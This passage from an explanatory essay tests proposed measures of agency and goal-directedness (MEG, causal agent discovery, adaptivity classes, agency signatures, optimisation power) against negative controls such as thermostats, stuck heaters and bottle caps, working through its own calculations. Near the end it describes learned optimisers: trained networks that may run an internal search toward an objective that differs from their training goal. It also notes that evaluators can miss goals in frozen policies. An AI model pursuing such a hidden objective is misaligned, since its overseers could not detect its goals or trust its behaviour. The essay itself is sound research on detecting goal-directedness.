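| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Policies close to random are the only negative controls in these experiments. The score at an error rate of 1 already follows from the theorem. The useful result is that scores fall towards zero well below that rate, even when a flexible network is used to search for a goal that fits the policy.

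A low score for an open goal could also mean that the search failed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound on the score, because the network can settle on a goal that isn't the best one. This hardly matters at an error rate of 0.9. If the errors are spread evenly over four possible moves, the policy takes the best move with probability 0.325, and no goal could predict its moves more than 0.014 nats per step better than guessing.

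The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Environment's reward | Open goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward roughly halves, although it rises a little at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well on a goal, success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. The open-goal score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fits a goal that rewards only those squares, which is harder to satisfy.

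The first row confirms that the search can miss the highest-scoring goal. The environment's reward is a utility function over states, so an ideal search would have found a goal scoring at least 37.8. But the network averaged 34.3, with an error bar of 2.6.

The two experiments also show that the measure can give a competent but imperfect system a low score. With one goal square, the score for the environment's reward is 37.8 for the optimal policy and 2.4 for one with an error rate of 0.1. The open-goal score falls only from 34.3 to 26.1. This is probably because the first score depends only on average reward. A random step beside the cliff can lose a lot of reward, so a policy that usually moves correctly can have the same average reward as a much more random model. A low score for a given goal is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks that goal.

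Neither experiment includes a regulator or a constant policy, so they leave open how MEG treats a thermostat or a jammed heater.

### Scoring heaters in a two-state room

The following calculations, which are not in the paper, apply its definition to a heated room. At each reading, the room is at 18 °C or 22 °C with equal probability. Heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and leaving the heater off lowers it by 2. The room ends up at 16, 20 or 24 °C, and only 20 °C is comfortable.

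The table gives scores for one decision. The goal "comfortable" assigns utility 1 to 20 °C and 0 to the other two temperatures. The goal "hot" assigns higher utility to higher final temperatures. The last column gives the highest score across all utility functions over the final temperature.

| System | "Comfortable" | "Hot" | Any goal about temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
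| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heater stuck off | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that heats 90% of the time | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The working thermostat heats at 18 °C and stays off at 22 °C, which is the only policy that keeps the room comfortable every time. It scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, because the two models differ only in their labels. Each has two equally likely situations and two actions, and only one action succeeds in each situation. Anyone who takes 0.69 as a sign of agency in the mouse but not in the thermostat therefore needs some fact from outside the model to justify the difference.

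If the thermostat is a valid negative control, this is a false positive with the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Under that interpretation the score is correct, because a working thermostat isn't random. But an engineer who doubts that a thermostat is an agent thinks it follows a fixed rule, and MEG doesn't include that alternative in its comparison. The agent-or-device test did include it, but still favoured "agent".

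The heater stuck on makes the room comfortable only when the room starts cold, which is half the time. Random guessing does equally well, so the best β and the score for "comfortable" are both 0. For "hot", the heater takes the best action every time and scores 0.69. Abel and colleagues make the same point informally when they say we could credit a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C with that goal.

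Even the stuck heater's zero for "comfortable" depends partly on how often the room is cold. If the room is cold at 90% of readings, the heater makes it comfortable 90% of the time and scores 0.37, almost twice the score of the mouse that is right 80% of the time. A working thermostat that misreads the temperature one time in ten also scores 0.37, because it has the same average utility. For this goal, MEG can't distinguish the two, even though only the thermostat responds to the room.

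The fair coin scores zero in every column, as the theorem guarantees. The biased coin scores zero for "comfortable" but 0.37 for "hot", although its actions don't depend on the room. These scores are calculated from the policies themselves. Estimating a zero score from a short record of coin flips would usually give a value slightly above zero.

### Adding up over time

If the weather puts the room back at 18 °C or 22 °C before each reading, the scores add up, and a thermostat that makes 100 correct choices scores 100 × 0.693, or about 69 nats. The thermostat passes the perfect CliffWorld policy's score of 37.8 at its 55th reading. A chess player who finds the one best move out of 30 scores ln 30, or about 3.4, which the thermostat passes at its fifth reading.

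The total score measures how strong the evidence is that a system isn't guessing. A score of 69 nats means that the model of a perfect thermostat makes the record about 10^30 times more probable than coin flips do. Even a very simple system can get a high total if its record is long, so before comparing two systems, we need to correct for the maximum score each could have reached.

The simplest correction is to divide by the ceiling, the sum of ln n over all decisions. The mouse that is right 80% of the time then gets 0.28, and the perfect mouse gets 1. The thermostat also gets 1, whether it has taken one reading or 100. Normalising removes the advantage of a long record, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks a thermostat should score below a mouse.

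Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, normalise differently. They object that MEG and similar measures confuse goal-directedness with capability, since a system may fail at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Their score is

(system's average return − random policy's return) / (best return within its capabilities − random policy's return)

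A random policy scores 0, a policy that makes full use of the agent's capabilities scores 1, and a policy that does worse than random gets a negative score. In the two-state room, with comfort as the return, the working thermostat scores 1, the fair coin 0 and the thermostat wired backwards −1.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could in theory handle cases like the stone, because it limits the best return to what the system is capable of. The approach has difficulty with the stuck heater if heating is its only capability. In the balanced room, its actual return, its best return and the random policy's return are all 50%, so the score is 0 divided by 0. In the room that is cold 90% of the time, its actual and best returns are both 90%, so it gets a perfect 1. Someone therefore has to decide what a heater could have done before the formula gives a sensible answer. This calculation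 isn't in either paper, and the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested are far from this extreme.

Another option is to average over actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the fraction of an agent's actions that are optimal as it crosses a grid, the entropy of its choices, and their distance from the optimal policy. The thermostat's fraction of optimal actions would be 1, while the stuck heater and the fair coin would each get 0.5. Entropy would distinguish the heater from the coin, since the heater is perfectly predictable. But per-action measures also vary with the task. In the study's grids, accuracy fell steadily as the agent's distance from the goal grew, up to about 20 steps, so systems can be compared fairly only if their tasks are about equally hard.

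### Which variables count as the goal?

MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG depends heavily on which variables the modeller chooses. Goals about a system's own actions are the extreme case. For example, they say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us very little.

The last column of the heater table shows that excluding a system's own actions from the goal, as the paper does, may not be enough to give deterministic controls low scores. All four deterministic systems score 0.69 there, although none of the utility functions includes the heater's actions, because the final temperature reveals too much about those actions. A utility that rises with temperature fits a heater stuck on, one that falls with temperature fits a heater stuck off, and one that favors extreme temperatures fits the backwards thermostat. So in this small room, a search over all goals about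 temperature has zero specificity on deterministic controls, consistent with the general proof that every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function. In a larger world, the states may reveal less about the actions, and then some deterministic policies would score lower.

Another theorem in the paper explains the pattern. Suppose a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate variable, so that they tell us nothing more about the outcome once we know that variable. Then the system's best score for goals about the intermediate variable is at least as high as its best score for goals about the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues conclude, reassuringly, that an agent with goals for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait a week.

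The theorem poses a problem for negative controls. Comfort depends on the heater only through the temperature, so moving the target from comfort to temperature can raise a score but not lower it. For the stuck heater, the score rises from 0 to 0.69. If the target is the device's own actions, every deterministic device gets the maximum score. A modeller can therefore make a control more likely to pass by choosing a more distant and coarser target, or more likely to fail by doing the opposite. Unless the modeller fixes the target before seeing the scores, the result reflects that choice as much as it reflects the control.

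MEG's dependence on the choice of target variables can also produce misleadingly low scores. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure, and that for a system that takes instructions, the target has to include the instruction. Suppose a room is at 20 °C and somebody sets the thermostat's dial to 18 °C or 22 °C at random. The thermostat heats when the dial is at 22 °C and stays off when it is at 18 °C, so the room always reaches the temperature on the dial. If the target is the final temperature alone, the thermostat scores zero, because it heats half the time and no fixed preference about temperature predicts when. If the target includes the dial, it scores 0.69. A researcher who left out the dial would wrongly take the zero as evidence that MEG gives thermostats low scores.

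The score also depends on the number of options. Suppose a modeller records four power settings instead of on and off, and that only full power makes a cold room comfortable and only "off" keeps a warm one comfortable. The same thermostat then scores ln 4, or 1.39, for the same switching. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this, but not for the choice of target.

MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG can't be calculated from observations alone, because the models depend on what other policies would have achieved. For the heater, this means knowing how cold the room would have become with the heater off. That is easy to find out for a room, but they expect the calculation to become intractable for large and complicated environments.

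### Opposite goals and a rewired thermostat

The thermostat wired backwards makes the room uncomfortable at every reading but still scores 0.69 for "comfortable". MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. They argue that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and that reliable failure is no more accidental than reliable success. For example, a mouse that avoids the cheese every time presumably knows where it is.

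For readers who prefer to give such policies a negative score, they suggest multiplying the score by −1 whenever the system does worse than random. The backwards thermostat would then score −0.69 for "comfortable". This works only when the goal is fixed in advance. A search over all utility functions of temperature also includes "uncomfortable", for which the same device scores +0.69, so the maximum is unchanged.

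A real thermostat can end up in this position without any change to its own behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for heat, and the air conditioner makes the room colder. Suppose that in the two-state room, a call for heat now lowers the temperature by 2 degrees and no call lets it rise by 2. The room goes from 18 °C to 16 °C and from 22 °C to 24 °C, and is never comfortable. MEG is 0.69 both before and after the rewiring.

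Levine concludes that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. MEG doesn't test for this, because it scores a system only in the conditions where somebody observed it. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limit of MEG, and add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that changing the environment and watching how the system responds might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but they leave that to future work.

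## Does testing for adaptation rule out the thermostat?

Connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater left its MEG score unchanged. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of rewiring as a test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock that happens to fit a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. An ordinary thermostat fails, because it keeps signalling for heat in a cold room whatever effect that signal has.

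The thermostat, which scored high on both earlier measures, therefore fails this test, as expected. But most trained AI policies also fail it, and a slightly more sophisticated thermostat would pass. Later frameworks by Kagan and colleagues and by Ferreira also exclude the ordinary thermostat, although neither of them tested a working one.

### Mechanism variables and interventions

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

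The ordinary variables in a causal model of one trial are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The paper gives each a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for its position is the chance of slipping, and the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

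An experimenter can intervene on an ordinary variable or on a mechanism. Lifting the mouse onto the left square changes an ordinary variable in one trial, and the mouse cannot plan for it. Putting the cheese mostly on the left from now on changes a mechanism. Over repeated trials the mouse can discover this and start choosing left, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once the learning has settled. The system must have some way to detect the change, since otherwise its failure to respond would show nothing.

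The experimenter finds the causal links by changing one variable and checking whether a second responds while the rest are held fixed. The mouse's rule changes when the cheese moves, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Two further checks distinguish goals from means, and decisions from other variables that respond.

- Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that the experimenter could remove, and the method labels it a utility.
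- Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to anything, and its rule stops responding. Since the rule responded only because of what the choice brought about, the method labels the choice a decision.

The check on decisions prevents a false positive in another of the paper's examples, a recommender system that predicts clicks with a model fitted to past users' data. If users begin to react differently to what they see, the fitted predictions change too. But the predictions would change even if nothing depended on them, so they do not count as a decision.

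Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure finds exactly the right decisions and utilities. One assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the two checks test for, which comes close to assuming that false positives don't occur. Under weaker conditions, they say, the procedure will find the decisions but "may generate false positives".

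The paper's one explicit case without an agent is a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. The mechanisms behind these three variables do not influence one another, so the procedure identifies no decisions. This control is certain to pass because the example is defined without the links that the procedure tests for. Like the paper's other examples, including the thermostat, it is a theoretical analysis, not an experiment on a device.

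### A thermostat whose heater cools the room

The procedure can test a thermostat fairly only with an intervention that changes which policy is best. Opening a window makes the room lose heat faster, but "heat when cold" is still the best rule, so even an ideal agent would keep it. Replacing the heater with something that cools reverses the best rule. The thermostat keeps the old rule, so the method detects no decision and no agent.

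The designers, however, would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. We can separate the thermostat's own goal-directedness from its builder's purpose by comparing what happens when we change the heater after the thermostat is finished with what happens when we tell the designers about the change before they start.

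However, once we include the designers, it is hard for any purpose-built object to fail the test. An appendix to the paper models a thermometer, which does even less than a thermostat, in three ways. If the model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision. If the model leaves out only the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have built a different one if people measured temperature on another scale. If the model leaves out only the correctness of the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues defend all three results as reasonable descriptions of the same situation and accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables.

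This choice is more pressing in large models, because the search for causal links requires many comparisons. With three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, each with only two settings, it can take up to 480, because there are 30 ordered pairs of variables and each is tested under 16 settings of the other four. In an online discussion of the paper, Kenton suggested merging variables when the search takes too much computation. He expected that merging would not change whether agency was present, but had no results to show it. The thermometer example fits his expectation, since all three models contain a decision somewhere. But whether the thermometer itself is the agent has a different answer in each model.

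### A thermostat that tests its own heater

The ordinary thermostat fails because it can't revise its rule, but a small addition, which isn't in the paper, would change that. Every morning, the modified thermostat switches its output on for ten minutes and off for ten minutes, and records which left the room warmer. If "on" left the room cooler than "off", it reverses its normal rule for the rest of the day. Otherwise, it uses the normal rule. It only has to store one bit until the next morning.

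If somebody replaces the heater with an air conditioner, this thermostat reverses its rule the next morning. If somebody cuts the wire so that its output does nothing, it keeps its normal rule however the room's temperature changes. It therefore adapts only when its output has an effect. It would also keep responding to the temperature if the temperature no longer affected anyone's comfort, so its utility is the temperature. The procedure labels this thermostat an agent with a goal about temperature.

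Adapting is not enough by itself. A cruder device that reversed its rule whenever the room's temperature moved away from the setting would also cope with the air conditioner. But with its wire cut, it would still reverse its rule at every cold draught. It would fail the check on decisions because its rule would change in response to the room even when the device had no influence on the room.

The new thermostat is a false positive for anyone who thinks that one bit of memory and a morning test cannot make an agent. A defender of the definition could answer that the new thermostat, unlike the old one, uses the heater because of what the heater does. Any definition with a sharp boundary will always count some simple devices just past that boundary as agents.

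In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, avoid a sharp line by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. They would assess how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and which changes in its environment and goal it can cope with. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which puts the thermostat at the low end of the scale without excluding it. A thermostat can easily be given a new goal by turning the dial, but it cannot cope with a reversed heater. The post gives no numbers, so there is no score to check against a control.

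### Is a frozen policy a correct negative or a miss?

Reinforcement learning policies usually stop learning when training ends, so they don't change their behavior if their actions begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but say that the learned policy "in general" is not one. This would apply to the network that chooses AlphaGo's moves, so the causal test would fail both that network, a plausible positive control, and the thermostat, a plausible negative control. The thermostat's failure is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because a test that fails nearly everything with fixed rules will fail thermostats too.

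Whether the verdict on the frozen policy is correct depends on what somebody wants to know. Suppose a mechanic accidentally swaps the wires to the left and right wheels of a delivery robot with a frozen policy. The robot now turns into a wall every time it reaches a certain corner. It keeps sending the wheel commands that worked in training, whether or not they work now. The thermostat attached to an air conditioner has the same limitation, and "not an agent" is a fair description of that limitation.

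With the wires in place, however, the same robot reaches its destination from many starting points and finds its way around people who block the corridor. Its failure to cope with swapped wires tells us little about whether it will keep heading for room 12, so for that purpose the negative verdict is a false negative. Kenton and colleagues partly concede this when they say that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires looking at how the system was created as well. If a safety evaluator tested only the frozen policy, a result of "no agent" would be no reason to think that the policy has no goal.

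A system with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. If the robot has a memory and was trained with the wires both ways round, it could start a turn, notice that it was going the wrong way and compensate. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can learn some things from their prompt.

It is then unclear whether the policy has changed. The rule that maps everything the robot has seen so far to an action is the same as before, but the robot's way of responding to a corner has changed, and either could be called its policy. The same ambiguity arises with the many household thermostats that have a switch for heating or cooling. Such a thermostat has a single fixed rule if the modeller treats the switch as one of its observations, but a rule that adapts if the modeller treats the switch as the way to give it information about the equipment. The causal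 test can't settle this, because the modeller has to decide what counts as an observation before the test begins.

### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues also use adaptation to identify agency, but they look for it in how a system transforms its input, without changing the effects of its actions. They write I for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise, and distinguish three classes.

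In Class I, the output is the input multiplied by a gain:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The gain α can vary over time, but the input does not affect it. The system has no memory, and anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. Simple reflexes and ordinary resistors are systems of this kind.

In Class II, a fixed transformation 𝒯 replaces the gain:

R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

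It can filter the input, apply a threshold to it or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs, so it may lose information. But the transformation never changes.

In Class III, each output affects how the system will transform the next input:

R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t
𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t)

Here 𝒢 is the rule for updating the transformation. Kagan and colleagues argue that a system must be in Class III to have agency, but that being in Class III doesn't guarantee it.

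They simulated one system from each class. The Class I example is a "thermostatic switch" whose gain alternates between two values:

α(t) = α_off [1 − s(t)] + α_on s(t)

where s(t) is a square wave that spends half its time at 0 and half at 1.

The Class II example is an ideal memristor. The input is a voltage V and the output is the current, V divided by the resistance. The resistance depends on an internal state η:

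ℛ(η) = R_off (1 − η) + R_on η
dη/dt = (R_off/β) × V/ℛ(η) − αη

R_off and R_on are the highest and lowest resistance. The current moves the state, and β sets how strongly it acts. When there is no input, the last term brings the state back towards zero at a speed set by α.

For Class III, they added a stage that adjusts the external signal u before it reaches the memristor, so that V = A u + b. The amplitude A and the offset b change slowly:

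dA/dt = γ_A (σ² − σ*²)
db/dt = γ_b (η* − η̄)

Here η̄ is a running average of the memristor's state and σ² is a running measure of how much its activity varies. The starred quantities are targets, and γ_A and γ_b set the speed of adjustment.

The researchers then compared the systems in three ways. First, they plotted output against input for a sine wave. A loop in this plot shows memory, because the same input gives different outputs depending on what came before. Second, they raised the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and ran a rolling regression, fitting a straight line to the output and input in four-second windows that advanced one second at a time. The slope of each line is the system's local gain. Third, they measured how far the output lagged behind a square wave input.

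| System | Output against input | Local gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | Two fixed levels of gain, no loop | Constant | None |
| Ideal memristor | A loop that retraces itself | Settles, then stays flat | Small and fixed |
| Adaptive memristor | A loop that drifts and changes shape | Rises clearly at 30 to 40 seconds | Grows steadily |

### Problems with the simulated controls

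The simulated thermostatic switch isn't a thermostat, because the model has no room, target temperature or feedback loop. Its gain follows a square wave that Kagan and colleagues say is independent of the input, so it is more like a lamp on a timer than a device that keeps a room warm. Because the switch holds nothing steady, we can't infer anything about regulators from its low classification.

The paper is also inconsistent about where real thermostats belong. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off control. The definitions fit Class II better. A thermostat keeps the heating on at both 12 °C and 19 °C, so nobody can recover the temperature from its output, and the paper says Class II transformations can include thresholds. Many thermostats also switch on at one temperature and off at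 a slightly higher one. Between the two, the output depends on which limit the room last crossed, which is a simple form of memory.

The ordinary thermostat is not an agent under either classification, since both fall short of Class III. The thermostat that tests its heater every morning may be one, because its rule depends on the results of its earlier outputs, which seems to be what the Class III equations describe. The paper puts even a thermostat that "dynamically adjusts a threshold" in Class I, but if yesterday's heating determines today's threshold, the equations suggest that it doesn't belong there.

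The rolling regression also needed more negative controls, such as a fixed filter made of a resistor and a capacitor, with the output taken across the resistor. This filter belongs in Class II because nothing about it adapts, but it passes fast signals and blocks slow ones. If its cutoff is at 1 cycle per second, a line fitted over whole cycles has a slope of about 0.01 when the input runs at 0.1 cycles per second and 0.99 at 10, so its local gain would rise steeply during the frequency sweep. Kagan and colleagues present a frequency-dependent rise in gain as a sign of adaptation in their Class III device, but this calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows that a fixed filter can produce one too.

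A slow change from outside would have a similar effect. If somebody gradually turned up the volume on an amplifier, its local gain would rise even though it stayed in Class I. The drifting loop and the growing lag are better evidence against a fixed filter, because they don't depend on a change in frequency, but they could still come from a component that was warming up or wearing out. Repeating each run with a different input would help, because the gain should then follow a different path if the system adapts to its own activity, while an outside drift would be the same both times.

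The line between Class II and Class III is also less clear than the simulations suggest. In the ideal memristor, V/ℛ(η) is the output current, so the next state depends only on the present state and the present output. The state sets the resistance, which determines how much current the next voltage produces. This fits 𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t), the equation that is supposed to distinguish Class III. Kagan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and reply that the form and parameters of the memristor's law stay fixed. The same is true of the adaptive memristor if we count A, b and the running averages as part of its state, since its targets and adjustment speeds never change. So a device's class depends on which quantities we call states and which we call parameters.

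The paper puts recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, in Class III. But when such a network is used as a frozen policy after training, its weights are fixed and only its state changes, as in the ideal memristor in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system, but their own classes also seem to require a choice of frame.

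### Is the adaptive memristor a false positive?

The Class III device, an adaptive memristor, is an electrical component whose input is slowly adjusted, and few people would call it an agent. Kagan and colleagues can accept this. They claim only that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, not that every system in Class III is one, so the memristor is not a false positive.

If that defence means the framework never classifies anything as an agent, no negative control can refute it. Only a positive control could, if a known agent fell into Class I or Class II. The paper simulates no positive controls. It cites existing models of biological neural networks as examples of Class III, but it doesn't apply the three comparisons to an animal, a neural culture or a model of either.

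In places, the paper also treats adaptivity as more than a necessary condition for agency, saying that it "can be regarded as a minimal expression of agency". On that reading, the adaptive memristor has a little agency, and anyone who disagrees can count it as a false positive.

The equation for the offset b makes this reading harder to accept. It raises b when the average state is below its target and lowers b when the average is above it. Engineers call this integral control, and many modern thermostats use it to hold a room at its setting. So one of the two adjustments that lift the memristor into Class III does for the component's internal state roughly what a thermostat does for a room. (The equation for the amplitude does something else. As printed, it raises A when the activity varies more than its target. Wherever a larger amplitude makes the activity more variable, this would drive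 the system away from the target, and some of the drift in the simulations may come from that.)

### A thermostat that cannot appraise significance

Ferreira's framework, published in September 2026, gives a system an "agency signature", a set of scores for the structural elements that the theory associates with agency. Each element scores 1 if it is fully present, ½ if it is partial or implicit, and 0 if it is absent. A system that scores 0 on any of the five compulsory elements (intent, perception, appraisal of significance, constraint, and feedback with revision) does not count as an agent, whatever its other scores.

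The thermostat fails on appraisal. To get even half a point, a system must evaluate its input using something it keeps beyond that input, such as a memory or a prediction of what an action would cause, and must weigh how much the situation matters rather than test a fixed rule. Ferreira states that storing a threshold and comparing the temperature with it does neither. The thermostat's lack of adaptation, which was decisive for Kenton and colleagues, counts for less here. It gets half a point for feedback with revision because it senses the effect of its own switching, even though no outcome changes how it behaves next time.

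The thermostat scores two points out of nine overall (22%), because the general part of the signature adds four elements to the five compulsory ones. But the percentage doesn't determine whether a system counts as an agent. A chat assistant with memory and tools counts as one at 39%, while a chatbot without persistent memory scores 33% and doesn't, and their scores differ only by half a point for appraisal. Ferreira identifies no other compulsory element that the thermostat lacks, so half a point for appraisal would apparently make it an agent at 28%, below the chatbot's 33%.

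Ferreira stipulates this verdict on the thermostat, describing the work as theoretical and reporting no empirical results. Ferreira says early on that a thermostat merely reacts, and the later rule against bare comparisons describes a thermostat so exactly that it may have been written with one in mind. A proposed measurement has the same problem. It would estimate part of a system's score from the share of its actions that begin with an appraisal, and actions triggered by a fixed threshold don't count toward that share. Since a thermostat acts only when the temperature crosses a threshold, its share is zero whatever its records contain, and the measurement passes this negative control by construction.

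The rules are at least explicit enough to apply to other devices, but they do not exclude every thermostat. Suppose a thermostat predicts the room's temperature at each of five power levels, adds the expected discomfort to the cost of electricity, and chooses the level with the lowest total. It uses predicted consequences and weighs them by degree, so it would seem to earn at least half a point for appraisal. Scorers might well disagree about such a device, and Ferreira leaves a protocol for checking the scores' reliability as an open problem. The signature would be closer to a measurement if several people independently scored records of unlabelled devices and got the same results.

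## Do bottle caps and other passive objects count as optimisers?

A bottle cap has no sensor, makes no choices and never changes its behaviour, so it would fail every test for adaptation. But it has a large effect, because water stays in a capped bottle and tends to escape from an open one. A measure based only on outcomes can therefore give the cap a high score. To avoid that result, some researchers also require an optimiser either to run an internal search or to recover from disturbance. Both requirements exclude the cap, but they give different answers for a thermostat and for a ball rolling in a bowl.

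### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs only a preference ordering and a baseline. The ordering ranks possible outcomes from worst to best. The baseline gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimising. The optimisation power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

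where P is the probability under the baseline. When all outcomes are equally likely, P is simply the share of outcomes that are at least as good. For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post comparing several such measures, gives 2 bits for achieving the second best of eight outcomes, since two of the eight do at least as well. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by luck, and an outcome that only one in a million would match earns about 20 bits.

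A bottle cap can also score 20 bits. In an invented example, a hiker carries a bottle of water in a rucksack. The water is treated as 20 equal portions, and if the bottle is open, each portion is as likely to spill as to stay, independently of the others. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely arrangements, and only one has all the water inside. With the cap on, all the water stays inside. If the preference is for more water in the bottle, the score is −log₂(1/1,048,576), which is 20 bits. If the cap let one portion leak, 21 arrangements would be at least as good (the perfect one and the 20 with a single portion missing), and the score would drop to 15.6 bits.

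A thermostat can earn the same score as a bottle cap. In the two-state room used for the MEG calculations, a heater that flips a coin makes the room comfortable half the time. A working thermostat makes it comfortable at every reading, so over 20 readings it also scores 20 bits. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a device that senses and responds from a piece of plastic.

Random behaviour doesn't quite score zero either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average optimisation power of the outcomes it might lead to. By that rule, the open bottle scores about 1.2 bits against its own baseline, because lucky outcomes earn points and unlucky ones never lose any. This matters most when somebody adds up many small scores. The coin-flipping heater averages half a bit per reading, so adding up 20 readings gives it 10 bits, half the thermostat's total. Ranking whole records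 by their number of comfortable readings brings the coin back down to 1.2 bits and leaves the thermostat at 20. (These calculations don't appear in either post.)

### When a high score is not enough

In 2018, the AI researcher Daniel Filan used the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions under which a system optimises whatever would go much worse without it. These definitions imply that the cap optimises for water staying in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose.

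Yudkowsky partly anticipates the problem by adding conditions that a system must meet before we treat it as having preferences. One condition rules out preferences chosen to fit the result. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits under a preference that ranks that exact sequence above all others. But describing the preference means spelling out the sequence, which also takes 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description of what happened. The cap meets this condition because "water in the bottle" is a short description.

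Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. This excludes the cap. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Similarly, "a rigid disc covers the opening" predicts everything the cap does. The cap still scores 20 bits, but the score no longer counts as a reason to call it an optimiser. Anyone who calculates the score without checking this condition will get a false positive on this negative control.

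Yudkowsky acknowledges that this condition depends on what the observer knows, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a machine with moving parts, as Nozick's Martians could. The condition also makes complicated organs hard to exclude. Filan's other example is his liver, without which he could not earn money. Few people could give a short mechanical description of a liver, but it seems absurd to say that it is optimising a bank balance.

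Yudkowsky says that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the post objected that the score depends only on how likely an outcome this good would be without an optimiser, and not on how well an optimiser would have done. If every plausible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The agent-or-device test has other faults, but it does compare two hypotheses.

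### Requiring an internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition excludes the bottle cap, which does not search for anything. The cap is instead a product of optimisation, because its designer considered possible ways of keeping water in a bottle.

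Hubinger and colleagues are interested in neural networks. Training searches for network weights that perform well, and it could produce a network that runs its own search with a different objective. We can't tell from good performance whether this has happened, because a network without any internal search may perform just as well. They also point out that even a brick or a bottle cap has a "behavioural objective", a goal that an observer could infer from what it does. The cap's objective may be only a tailored utility function, like the one that made the jammed heater a perfect optimiser.

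Most of the usual negative controls fail the search requirement. An ordinary thermostat fails because it considers no alternatives. Plants also fail, since Hubinger and colleagues describe them as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected. Humans pass, and so does TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to search over future states.

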